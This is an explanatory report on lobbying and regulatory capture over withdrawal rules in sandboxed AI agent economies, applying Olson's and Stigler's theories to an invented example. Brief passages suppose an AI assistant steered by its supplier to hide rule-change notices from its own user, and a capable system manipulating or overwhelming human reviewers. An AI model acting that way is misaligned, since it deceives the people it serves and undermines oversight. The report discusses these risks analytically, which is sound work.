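# Lobbying and capture of the operators of sandboxed AI agent economies

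## What is a sandboxed agent economy, and who decides what may leave it?

A sandboxed agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade behind a boundary that limits what can pass into the human economy. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and can search, negotiate and pay. Its earnings belong to its deployer, the firm or person who runs it, and most deployers will eventually want to turn them into money or goods outside. Some governing body has to decide how much may come out, how fast and at what charge. If a few firms hold most of the value inside, they have the most to gain from looser rules and may lobby for them.

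The term "sandbox economy" comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. The paper classifies agent economies along two independent dimensions, origin and permeability. Someone may build an agent economy intentionally, for instance to experiment safely, or it may arise spontaneously because many people start using agents. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox affect the outside economy, and vice versa. They concede that a spontaneous, fully permeable sandbox is the same thing as agents taking part in the existing economy, and they think the world is heading toward this by default. They still use the word "sandbox" because it makes the alternatives visible.

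They want a boundary mainly to stop financial contagion, in which a failure in one market spreads to others. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs appear to have set off a stock market collapse too fast for any human to react. Agents that negotiate and pay at machine speed could cause something similar, and in a permeable sandbox the damage would reach people who never took part.

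### Why the boundary cannot be closed

Sealing the sandbox completely would remove that danger, but Tomašev and colleagues say a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". Agents act for people and businesses that buy and sell in ordinary currencies. In one of the paper's examples, two personal assistants compete to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way on some of its user's preferences, and the other pays it in a virtual agent currency. The first assistant can later spend that currency to win concessions on a request that matters more to its user. The currency has value only because it can eventually help a user get a room or some other real thing.

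A second paper from largely the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls this the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, and every channel for those effects could also let harm through. The sandbox's operator can choose where value crosses the boundary and on what terms, but has to let some of it cross.

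### The forms a withdrawal rule can take

A withdrawal rule is any fee, cap, delay or approval that governs converting earnings inside the sandbox into money or goods outside it. Neither paper sets out a scheme of such rules, but their proposals include the elements needed for one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might use their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange into ordinary money. Withdrawal rules would naturally apply at that exchange.

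- A *fee* takes a share of each withdrawal. The money can fund a reserve that compensates outsiders for losses, and the charge discourages rapid movement in and out. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes small taxes on dealings between agents, modelled on the "Tobin tax" that economists designed to calm currency speculation. A withdrawal fee applies the same device at the boundary.
- A *cap* limits how much can leave in a given period, and so limits the size of the shock that a panic inside can send out. The nearest precedent in the agent literature concerns community currencies, which circulate within a town or a group. Some designers would keep their exchange into other money to a fairly low limit, though there the purpose is to keep value local.
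- A *delay* protects outsiders from speed. If an inside price collapses or a fraud succeeds, overseers have time to find out before the proceeds are gone. *Virtual Agent Economies* has automated systems placing temporary holds on suspicious accounts and transactions while they gather evidence.
- *Human approval* puts a person between the request and the payment. It guards against cases that nobody foresaw when writing the automatic rules.

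Approval is probably the weakest of the four when volume is high. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes it as likely necessary but possibly not enough, since a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send more requests than they could read. An operator would presumably combine several forms, such as a fee on everything and approval above a threshold.

### One operator or many

The operator is the body that sets and enforces the sandbox's rules. It may be an agency, a foundation, a consortium, a company or a group of voting token holders. Referring to a single operator is a simplification. Tomašev and colleagues argue that permeability results from the choices of many people and firms and that no single actor controls it, so anyone who wants to change it faces a collective action problem.

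Two inferences follow for the study of lobbying. First, an operator controls its own withdrawal rule but not permeability as a whole. If agents inside a sandbox take over work that people outside used to do, those people lose income even if no deployer withdraws any money. Second, where value can leave through several gates with different operators, the gate with the loosest rule matters most. A 10% fee at one gate protects nobody if a deployer can easily move the same earnings to another that charges 2%. The assumption of a single operator therefore fits an intentional sandbox with one controlled exchange better than it fits other arrangements.

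It fits the present badly. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need, because those systems make the companies' own products more useful. Chan thinks the incentive is weaker for infrastructure that manages systemic risk, such as emergency halts on agent activity. Chan also notes that private builders could favour some agents over others, for example by secretly exempting them from anti-bot defences. It is still unclear whether they will. Meanwhile, PYMNTS reported in *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* in November 2026 that rival AI companies were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate.

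### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox, unlike a sandboxed agent economy, is a legal trial in which officials relax particular rules for a firm so that it can test a product under supervision. Croke Fairchild's *The Agent Economy in CLARITY* (2026), a law firm's commentary from July, describes one in CLARITY, then a bill before the US Congress. The securities and commodities regulators would jointly admit firms with at most 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue. Each firm could raise or commit no more than $20 million of other people's money in the trial, and would have two years, with a possible third, to reach a permanent legal footing.

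A regulatory sandbox sets a boundary around a firm's legal obligations, while a sandbox economy sets one around a market. The two can overlap, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend regulatory sandboxes for testing small agent economies on defined tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid. But the size limits in the CLARITY bill would exclude the kind of firm whose influence this report examines.

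### What exists in 2026

Agents already pay for things. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, lists four emerging payment standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets a user buy from a merchant within a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, handles payments between machines. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Under x402, a program requests data or a service from a website, the site returns a price, the program signs a payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain.

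Payment counts for x402 are a poor measure of trade. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic, with over 87% of them below ten cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million settlements on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets in the same linked cluster. Independent trade came to between about $188,000 and $20.3 million, where the lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service they could name.

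Hodge instead estimated how much of the commerce comes from agents rather than ordinary scripts. Screening out suspicious flows on three blockchains left $25.6 million since May 2025, of which 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked agentic. The test may undercount, since an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price looks like a script, but the sums are still tiny. MPP started smaller still, settling about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

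More importantly, x402 has no boundary. Hodge found that 99.6% of its value settled in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar that people also use for much else. A deployer whose agent earns USDC already holds outside money, so there is nothing to withdraw and no withdrawal rule to lobby against. No human approves the payments either, and Hodge observes that the process has no point at which a payment could be held or queued for review. The protocol's foundation, which launched in July 2026 with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, makes some rules, but its role is to maintain a technical standard. Agent marketplaces have also appeared, including one that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched in June 2026, where agents hire each other and settle the bill themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

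Intentional agent markets exist mainly in research. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates markets in which agents drive prices into a destructive spiral, or in which one deceptive seller floods the listings under many identities. *Diagon* (2026) is a testbed where agents can trade their assigned tasks instead of doing them alone, and where experimenters vary the market's rules. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) comes closer to a working sandbox, because real goods left the market at the end. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude, the company's model, about their tastes. Each employee's agent then bargained on a trading floor for a book that employee would like. But nobody accumulated earnings, and a book swap among colleagues needs no reserve against outside losses.

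So none of these cases yet has a rule that restricts withdrawing substantial value from a deliberately bounded agent market, which is the kind of rule firms might lobby over. Claims about how firms would behave have to rest on theory and on comparable institutions.

### What counts as capture

*Distributional AGI Safety* briefly warns that powerful interests could capture the infrastructure of an agent market, but it does not define "capture". In this report, a rule-setter is captured when a group it governs steadily shifts its decisions away from its mandate and in the group's favour.

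That definition excludes some decisions that benefit deployers. Suppose deployers show the operator several years of records in which outside losses never used more than half the reserve, and the operator checks the figures, finds them sound and lowers the fee. The deployers asked for the change and profit from it, but this is consultation, and the operator has done its job. An operator that refused to hear from deployers would make worse rules, because they know things about the market that it does not. If the operator instead lowers the fee on its own initiative because a new monitoring system has made losses rarer, deployers gain through no effort of their own, and this is just a change of policy. It starts to look like capture when the operator repeatedly accepts weak evidence from deployers that it could have checked and discounts good evidence from outsiders, since a single bad decision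 might be an honest mistake.

The definition judges the operator against its mandate, so it misses cases in which firms get the mandate itself rewritten, for example from protecting outsiders to promoting growth. Outsiders would be no better off if the operator then followed the new mandate faithfully.

### The running example

A simple case makes the incentives easier to follow. Its figures are invented, and nothing in the measurements above supports these particular numbers.

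Let V be the inside value, the total worth of what all deployers hold in the sandbox. Suppose three large deployers hold 30%, 20% and 10% of V, and 40,000 small ones share the remaining 40%. Some concentration like this is plausible. When Anthropic re-ran the Project Swap trading floors, it found that an agent's bargaining results depended more on its model than on its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues fear a loop in which wealthier users buy better agents, which then win them more wealth. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues say the supply of agents may become as concentrated as the supply of the large models behind them, though suppliers and deployers need not be the same firms.

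Deployers withdraw all of V within a year, and the operator charges a 10% fee that funds a reserve to cover outsiders' losses. The operator's mandate is to protect outsiders. A proposal would halve the fee to 5%, saving deployers a combined 5% of V. The smaller reserve would leave two million outsiders with additional uncovered losses that together average 6% of V a year. These losses exceed the saving because, by assumption, an outside business that isn't compensated may fail to pay others. If V were $1 billion, deployers would save $50 million and outsiders would lose an average of $60 million.

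The proposal therefore does more harm than good, and an operator that understood the figures and kept to its mandate would reject it. A lobbying campaign for it costs $2 million, whatever the size of V.

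## Why would a few large deployers organise when everyone else does not?

If the operator halves the withdrawal fee, every deployer pays less, whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. Economists call a benefit that reaches a whole group in this way a collective good. Each deployer would rather free-ride, which means enjoying the lower fee while the others pay for the lobbying. If they all free-ride, nobody lobbies and the fee stays at 10%.

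The economist Mancur Olson made this problem central to the study of lobbying. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that the members of a large group generally won't act together to further a common interest, even when all of them are rational, all would gain and all agree on what to do. Many social scientists had assumed that they usually would. Small groups can behave differently, especially if one member has far more at stake than the rest.

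### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson's illustration is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. The group's total gain, V_g, is the assessed value of all their property multiplied by the rebate per dollar. Each owner receives a fraction F of that gain, in proportion to the property they own. If lobbying costs C, an owner comes out ahead by paying the entire bill whenever F × V_g is greater than C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives Olson's condition:

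F > C/V_g

If even one member meets it, Olson presumes that the group will get its collective good.

A withdrawal fee resembles a property tax, since both take a percentage of what someone holds and a lower rate is worth most to the biggest holder. In the running example, the inside value V corresponds to the assessed property and the five-point cut to the rebate, so V_g is 5% of V. When V is $1 billion, C/V_g is $2 million divided by $50 million, or 4%, and any deployer with more than 4% of the inside value would profit by paying for the whole campaign alone. All three large deployers hold more than that, while the small ones hold 0.001% each.

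| | Share of V | Gain or loss when V is $1 billion | V at which paying $2 million alone breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deployer | 30% | gains $15 million | $133 million |
| Second deployer | 20% | gains $10 million | $200 million |
| Third deployer | 10% | gains $5 million | $400 million |
| Each small deployer | 0.001% | gains $500 | $4 trillion |
| Each outsider | none | loses $30 | $67 trillion |

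The last row assumes that a campaign to defend the fee would also cost $2 million. No outsider would ever pay for one alone.

### Why growth can start a campaign

Suppose the sandbox is young and V is $50 million. Halving the fee would save the largest deployer $750,000, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on lobbying. If V later reaches $150 million while the fee, the shares and the cost of lobbying stay the same, the saving rises to $2.25 million and the campaign pays for itself. Growth in V alone creates the incentive to lobby, without deployers becoming greedier or the operator becoming weaker. An operator that hears no complaints in the early years therefore learns little about how deployers will behave later.

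This result depends on two simplifications. One is that the campaign is certain to succeed. If it raised the chance of a cut by only 25 percentage points, its expected value would fall to a quarter and the largest deployer's threshold would rise from $133 million to $533 million. Uncertainty therefore delays the campaign, but enough growth would still make it worthwhile.

The other simplification, the fixed cost of lobbying, matters more. If the cost rose in proportion to V, growth would not change whether lobbying pays. A campaign costing 2% of V would never repay the largest deployer, which saves only 1.5% of V. Lawyers and analysts presumably don't charge five times as much because the market has grown fivefold, but rival campaigns might push up each other's spending as the stakes rise. The prediction holds as long as costs grow more slowly than V, which seems likely where the other side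 doesn't lobby.

Olson also asked how much of a collective good a lone member would buy. Suppose that V is $1 billion and that deployers can win the cut one percentage point at a time. The first point costs $1 million, the second $2 million and so on, because the operator resists larger demands more strongly. Each point saves the deployers $10 million in total, but the largest receives only $3 million of that, so it has no reason to go beyond the third point. The deployers as a group would gain from continuing until the fee had almost disappeared, but the largest ignores the 70% of the benefit that goes to others. Free-riding gives outsiders some accidental protection by keeping the campaign smaller than the deployers' combined interest would justify.

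### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorted groups by whether their members have a reason to contribute. A *privileged* group has at least one member who would gain even if it paid the full cost alone. An *intermediate* group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether the others are contributing, so they may reach an agreement. In a *latent* group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, and nobody contributes without a separate reason.

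One sandbox can move through these categories as it grows. Below $40 million, the fee cut is worth less to all the deployers combined than the $2 million a campaign costs. Between $40 million and about $67 million, the cut is worth more than the campaign costs, but the campaign would need money from thousands of small deployers, who have no reason to contribute. From there to $133 million, the three large deployers could split the cost and all gain, although none would pay it alone. Olson thought groups in this position might or might not succeed. Above $133 million, the deployers are a privileged group, and the largest can act alone.

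The three firms are presumably rivals inside the sandbox, but Olson argues that the same firms can be rivals for one purpose and allies for another. Firms that hold back output to keep prices high need every competitor to join in, because one that refuses can take their customers. Firms that want a lower tax welcome any help, and if one refuses, they lose only its contribution. A withdrawal fee is like the tax, so deployers that would never manage to fix prices together could still lobby together for a lower fee.

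Once the largest deployer can act alone, it may end up paying the whole cost for 30% of the benefit, while the other deployers spend nothing and share the rest. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgement by the word.

The largest deployer could threaten to drop the campaign unless the others contributed. Olson thought such threats would rarely convince anyone, because the member with the most to gain would also lose the most by carrying them out. Above $200 million, the second deployer would also pay for the whole campaign if it had to, so each of the two might wait for the other to go first. Olson conceded that a privileged group could fail for this reason but doubted that its members would keep making the same mistake forever. In the sandbox, such a stand-off would probably delay the campaign more than prevent it.

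If all 40,000 small deployers gave $50, they would raise the full $2 million and each would still be $450 better off. But one $50 contribution has no noticeable effect on the campaign, and a deployer that keeps its $50 still gets the $500 if the fee falls, so it makes sense for each of them to do nothing.

### Why outsiders stay silent

Outsiders together have more at stake than deployers, and they could fund a $2 million campaign to keep the fee by paying $1 each. Most people would pay $1 if doing so saved them $30, but the campaign is just as likely to succeed without any one outsider's dollar.

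Olson listed three obstacles that add up as a group gets larger. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit. Any small subset of members is less likely to gain enough to do the work for the rest. The group also becomes harder to organise, because somebody has to find the members, bargain with them and run whatever body they set up. Outsiders face all three obstacles, and may not know that they form a group. A shopkeeper who supplies a business that sells to a deployer might not know that the size of a reserve fund affects whether the bills get paid.

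Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explains this by selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. The American Farm Bureau grew this way. From 1914 the US federal government shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states required a county to form a farmers' association before it could have an agent. Farmers who joined received technical publications and had first call on the agent's time. By 1921 these benefits, rather than lobbying, had drawn 466,000 members into the national federation, which gave it the numbers to lobby.

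Outsiders would need something similar, such as a small-business association that already sells them insurance, or a publicly funded consumer advocate that does not depend on their contributions. Olson also accepted that his theory was of little use for charities and religious bodies, whose members often act for reasons other than their own gain. People who oppose a fee cut on principle might therefore take part even with only $30 at stake, though the theory gives a strong reason to expect few of them.

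### Do larger groups really do worse?

Even if each outsider does almost nothing, two million of them together might still outweigh one large campaign. Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) models when this could happen.

In the model, several groups compete over a decision, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The prize may have a public part, which every member enjoys in full regardless of the group's size, and a private part, which the members divide. Each extra unit of effort costs a member more than the last. The result depends on how steeply that cost rises, which Esteban and Ray measure by an elasticity, the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit rises when the member's effort rises by 1%.

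If a group competing for a wholly private prize doubles in size, each member's stake halves. When the elasticity of marginal cost is 1, as when total cost grows with the square of effort, each member does about half as much and the group's total effort hardly changes. At a higher elasticity, members cut back by less than half, so the larger group makes more effort in total and is more likely to win. Below 1, the larger group can still do better if enough of the prize is public. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, half of each member's benefit must come from the public part. Olson's conclusion holds for groups of every size only if the marginal cost of effort never rises and the prize is wholly private.

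The model gives outsiders some hope when applied to the sandbox. Esteban and Ray point out that each hour a person gives up makes their remaining time scarcer, whereas a group that can borrow freely can spend a second million dollars almost as easily as the first. They therefore expect lobbies to be broad where people of modest means contribute time, and narrow where rich groups contribute money. Outsiders would mostly give time, so large numbers would help them.

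The kind of prize at stake favours deployers. Esteban and Ray treat a tariff rate as public within an industry, because each producer gets the same protection however many producers there are. A lower withdrawal fee is public in the same sense. A reserve fund is closer to a private prize, since money drawn by one claimant is no longer available to others.

A more serious difficulty is that the model ignores the effort needed to get started. Suppose the two sides together are already putting in at least $2 million worth of effort. One more dollar's worth then changes the odds by at most one in two million, which is worth 0.0015 cents to somebody with $30 at stake. Two million people might each contribute that much if getting started took no effort. In practice, each would first have to discover the proposal, understand what it meant for them and find out where to object, so most would sensibly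 not bother.

Esteban and Ray also assume that all members of a group are identical, and they deliberately exclude members who would pay the full cost themselves. Their result therefore weakens the claim that a large group must lose, but not the claim that the largest deployer will act. Outsiders might resist more than Olson would expect, but they would still face a campaign that the largest deployer had already funded.

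### Would large deployers lobby alone or together?

Olson's evidence on business lobbies came from mid-twentieth-century America. In almost half of the trade associations that the political scientist V. O. Key described, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the cost. About 5% of the National Association of Manufacturers' members supplied about half of its money. These figures fit the prediction that large members pay for lobbying that also benefits small ones, but associations also sell services, and big firms may buy more of them.

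Bombardini and Trebbi (2012), in *Competition and Political Organization*, used data on lobbying expenditures to compare how US industries sought trade protection. Firms tended to lobby individually in industries with concentrated production and distinctive products, and through a sector-wide association in more competitive industries. This is because a firm whose product has few close substitutes can use a tariff on that product alone to raise its price and keep most of its customers. If there are many close substitutes, its customers will switch, so the firm does better to seek a tariff that covers the whole industry.

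This partly supports the lobbying thresholds. A sandbox in which three deployers hold 60% of the value looks like a concentrated industry, so one would expect its large firms to lobby separately. But the firms in Bombardini and Trebbi's concentrated industries often sought protection for their own products, which is not a collective good, so their separate lobbying does not show that a large firm will pay for a benefit its rivals share. A deployer with a choice might well ask for a private exemption instead of a lower fee for everybody.

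### Does AI make organising cheaper, and for whom?

If AI tools cut the cost of a campaign from $2 million to $200,000, every threshold in the table would fall to a tenth. The largest deployer would start lobbying when V reached about $13 million, while a small deployer would still need V to reach $400 billion before paying for a campaign alone. An equal percentage cut in everyone's lobbying costs therefore makes the first campaign start earlier but doesn't change the order of the players.

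Scattered people could gain more if AI reduced their particular difficulties, such as finding each other and agreeing what to say. But this would remove only the third of Olson's obstacles. Suppose software could contact all two million outsiders for free and ask each to pledge $1 if enough others did the same. Olson considered a similar scheme and rejected it. If the campaign can go ahead without a given person's pledge, that person has no selfish reason to make one, and if it needs every pledge, anyone can hold out for a bribe. Easier communication would still help people who want to contribute but don't know how, and there may be many of them.

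The documented cases mostly involve mass comments to regulators, and the clearest use of the software has been on the side of business. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, whereas items before the board usually attract a handful of comments. The public affairs consultant who ran the campaign did not respond when asked who paid for it or what it cost, so the case does not show how much cheaper such campaigns have become.

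The evidence does not fully support the headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI for these messages, though the company offers AI tools for personalising them. The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Five replied, of whom two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. That ratio is worrying, but five replies are far too few to draw conclusions about the other 20,000. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the newspaper that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned of a legal challenge.

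Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters opposing a rule to phase out gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rule. Olson's argument would lead us to expect a large member to fund a group's common cause, but the Council did not answer questions about how it used Chevron's money.

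The rule's supporters also organised. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) counts 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages, 10,000 phone calls and 146 people who appeared in person. Most residents would gain only slightly cleaner air, so on Olson's reasoning few of them should have taken part. But the Sierra Club already had staff and supporters, many of whom presumably cared about more than their own health.

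In November 2026 the board kept the rule but weakened it. According to Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026), the board moved the start date from January 2027 to January 2028 and exempted low-income owners and buildings where the change would be difficult. CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters* (2026) gives the vote as 16–1 and reports that up to half of the owners replacing a heater could skip the switch to electric. The case shows at least that a dispersed group can speak up if somebody has organised it beforehand.

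Automated comments can also fail completely. The public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied a 2023 British consultation on smoking and youth vaping (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). Nobody has identified the sender. The bot responses consisted only of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could have produced without generative AI. The department left them out of its analysis (Bot Mutiny, 2026; Bowthorpe, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, 2026), and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

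These bots were easy to spot because nearly all of them answered the same three questions and wrote nothing. Letters that a language model has varied one by one would be much harder to tell from real ones. An operator might respond by ignoring how many letters it receives, and there are good reasons to. Until September 2026, a person commenting on a proposed US federal rule through regulations.gov could attach a file and claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million. They also found that a proposal with a reported 500,000 comments had received about 164,000. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, add that US law does not require agencies to consider the number of comments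 and gives more weight to the arguments.

If the operator of a sandbox adopted the same policy, it would be harder to fool, but outsiders, such as two million people with $30 each at stake, would lose one of their few advantages, their numbers. The largest deployer could still commission a technical study of the reserve from people who know the market, for a small part of the $15 million it expects to save. Fake comments may therefore hurt outsiders even when the operator catches them all.

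There is much less evidence that AI helps scattered people act together. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, mainly because ordinary people were using AI to write them. If Chen is right about the cause, AI has removed a barrier to dealing with officials. But people who complain about their own bank hope to get their own money back, so free-riding isn't an issue. It is an issue for an objection to a fee cut, because the benefit is shared among two million people and the person who writes the objection gets almost none of it.

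### Whose side would an outsider's agent take?

A personal AI assistant might help solve the outsiders' problem. It could read every notice the operator published, work out that a smaller reserve exposed its user to losses, and draft an informed objection for a few cents. The user would have little to do except approve it. If millions of assistants did this, the fixed expense and effort that keep outsiders silent would almost disappear.

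This would work only if the assistants served their users faithfully. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that companies that develop agents or offer them to the public may steer them towards the companies' own interests. They find that no rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts. Their main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends products and can buy from competing websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the result. They infer from this that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but do not show that it has done so.

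The conflict could be sharper in a sandbox economy. Suppose the company that supplies an outsider's assistant is also the largest deployer, and the proposal that would cost the user $30 would save the company $15 million. The company could design the assistant's daily summary to leave out notices from the operator. The user would then never learn of the proposal, whereas a shopper who suspects a biased recommendation can compare prices elsewhere. Nobody has documented an agent that hides rule changes from its user, but the possibility makes it risky to rely on assistants from large deployers to represent outsiders.

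Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that the law should treat these companies as fiduciaries, which would owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does to a beneficiary. The duty would apply within the task the user delegated. A user who had asked an assistant to watch for threats to their business could complain if it did not tell them about the fee. A user who had only asked it to manage a calendar and pay the bills probably could not, and most outsiders would have no reason to ask an assistant for more than that.

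## What would large deployers ask for?

So far the large deployers have wanted only a lower withdrawal fee for everybody. This would help them because they have the most to withdraw, but it would also help their rivals and attract new ones. A large deployer might do better with a lower fee for itself alone, or with a strict rule that it can afford to follow and its competitors can't.

### Regulation as something firms demand

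Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry obtains its regulation and the rules work mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

The state can lawfully do things no firm can, such as take people's money or forbid them to trade, so politicians have something to offer. In return, a political party needs votes and resources, including campaign contributions. Voters often don't resist, for much the same reasons that outsiders stay silent about the fee. The operator of a sandbox may not need votes, but it has a similar power over deployers because it can refuse to let them withdraw their earnings.

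Stigler listed four things an industry may seek. Each has a plausible counterpart in a sandbox, though these counterparts are inferences.

- *A subsidy.* US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, including airlines that carried no mail. A lower withdrawal fee has much the same effect, because deployers keep money that would otherwise go into the reserve.
- *Control of entry.* The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Deployers might ask for a costly licence to run agents, or a long wait before a newcomer's first withdrawal.
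- *Control of substitutes and complements.* Butter producers want less margarine and more bread. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Deployers might want the operator to block a rival sandbox or provide cheap computing power.
- *Price-fixing.* A US ban on paying interest on demand deposits, the kind that customers can withdraw at any time, stopped banks from competing for them. Deployers might seek a minimum price for agents' services.

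Only the subsidy resembles a general loosening of the withdrawal rule. Control of entry is a restriction, and Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power would seek it.

### Why firms avoid benefits they must share

Stigler's main example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every new firm that started refining. Stigler concluded that an industry would prefer cash only if its elasticity of supply was small, meaning that higher profits would attract little extra production.

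The same reasoning applies to a general fee cut. Suppose V is $1 billion, so the largest deployer withdraws $300 million and keeps $270 million after the 10% fee. At 5% it would keep $285 million. But the lower fee makes running agents more profitable for everyone, including firms that have not yet entered. If newcomers take enough business to reduce the largest deployer's inside earnings to $284 million, it keeps about $270 million, as before. Losing just over 5% of its business therefore cancels the benefit, ignoring any costs it saves by doing less.

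It is hard to predict how quickly newcomers would arrive. Entry could be fast because software is cheap to copy, but competing successfully might require something scarce, such as a leading AI model that its owner will not license to rivals. Stigler made a similar point about tariffs, which keep their value for existing producers when the industry depends on a specialised resource such as oil-producing land. Deployers that control a scarce resource have less reason to fear that newcomers will take the benefit of a lower fee.

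### Three requests

A large deployer could ask for a general loosening, for a private exemption, or for rules that stay strict for its rivals.

| Request | Who gains | Who pays | How visible it is | Does free-riding arise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loosening | All deployers, including newcomers | Outsiders | Easy to see, because the published rule changes | Yes |
| Private exemption | The exempt deployer | Outsiders and the deployer's rivals | Easy to hide if the operator decides case by case | No |
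| Strict rules for rivals | Established deployers | Newcomers, small deployers and their customers | The rule is public, but its purpose can look like safety | Yes, but only among established deployers |

A private exemption could be a fast lane that skips the usual delay, a higher cap, or a "trusted deployer" tier with a lower fee. Suppose the largest deployer pays 5% while everyone else still pays 10%. It saves $15 million, as it would under the general cut, but no other deployer saves anything. Nobody can free-ride on a private exemption, so Olson's obstacle to lobbying for collective goods doesn't apply. Size still matters, because a small deployer with $500 at stake could not afford a $2 million campaign even if it kept the entire benefit.

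The exemption is also worth more than the fee it saves, because it gives the deployer a price advantage over its rivals that a general cut would not. The exempt deployer keeps 95 cents of every dollar it earns inside, while its rivals keep 90, so it could charge about 5% less for the same service and still keep as much from each sale.

Outsiders have even less reason to object, because the reserve loses $15 million instead of $50 million. If outsiders' uncovered losses shrink in proportion, each loses an average of $9 instead of $30. They may also never hear about the exemption, because the published fee is still 10%. An operator that approves withdrawals individually might not need to record an exemption, since it could approve one firm's requests faster. Chan worries about the same kind of favour in the form of secret exemptions from anti-bot defences.

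The exempt deployer's rivals are more likely to object. The second-largest deployer has $200 million inside, understands the market and would soon notice a competitor undercutting it. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) criticised earlier accounts of capture for overlooking such conflicts. For example, the large trunk airlines and the regional airlines had different interests, and those accounts could not predict which the regulator would favour.

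A tier open to any firm with at least $100 million inside the sandbox could satisfy the other large deployers. It would admit all three large deployers and exclude the 40,000 small ones. This would bring back a little free-riding, but only among those three firms.

Such a tier is not necessarily capture, since a deployer with audited records and money set aside for losses may be safer than an unknown one. But holding a lot of value is not evidence of safety. A sudden withdrawal by a firm with 30% of V is the largest shock a single deployer could cause, and caps and delays exist to contain such shocks. An operator that kept to its mandate would therefore base the tier on conduct and financial security, and would be especially careful about raising the largest firm's cap.

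If each of the three large deployers won its own private exemption, 60% of V would leave on easier terms without the deployers cooperating. This also complicates the view of Tomašev and colleagues that changing a sandbox's permeability requires collective action.

### Why a large firm might want strict rules

A firm that has won an exemption has a reason to defend the ordinary rule. If the operator later cut everyone's fee to 5%, the exempt deployer would save nothing and lose its advantage. Small deployers would then lose the one firm that might have paid for a campaign to cut the fee for everyone. Outsiders would gain an ally in defending the rule, but only the part that still applied to the exempt firm's rivals.

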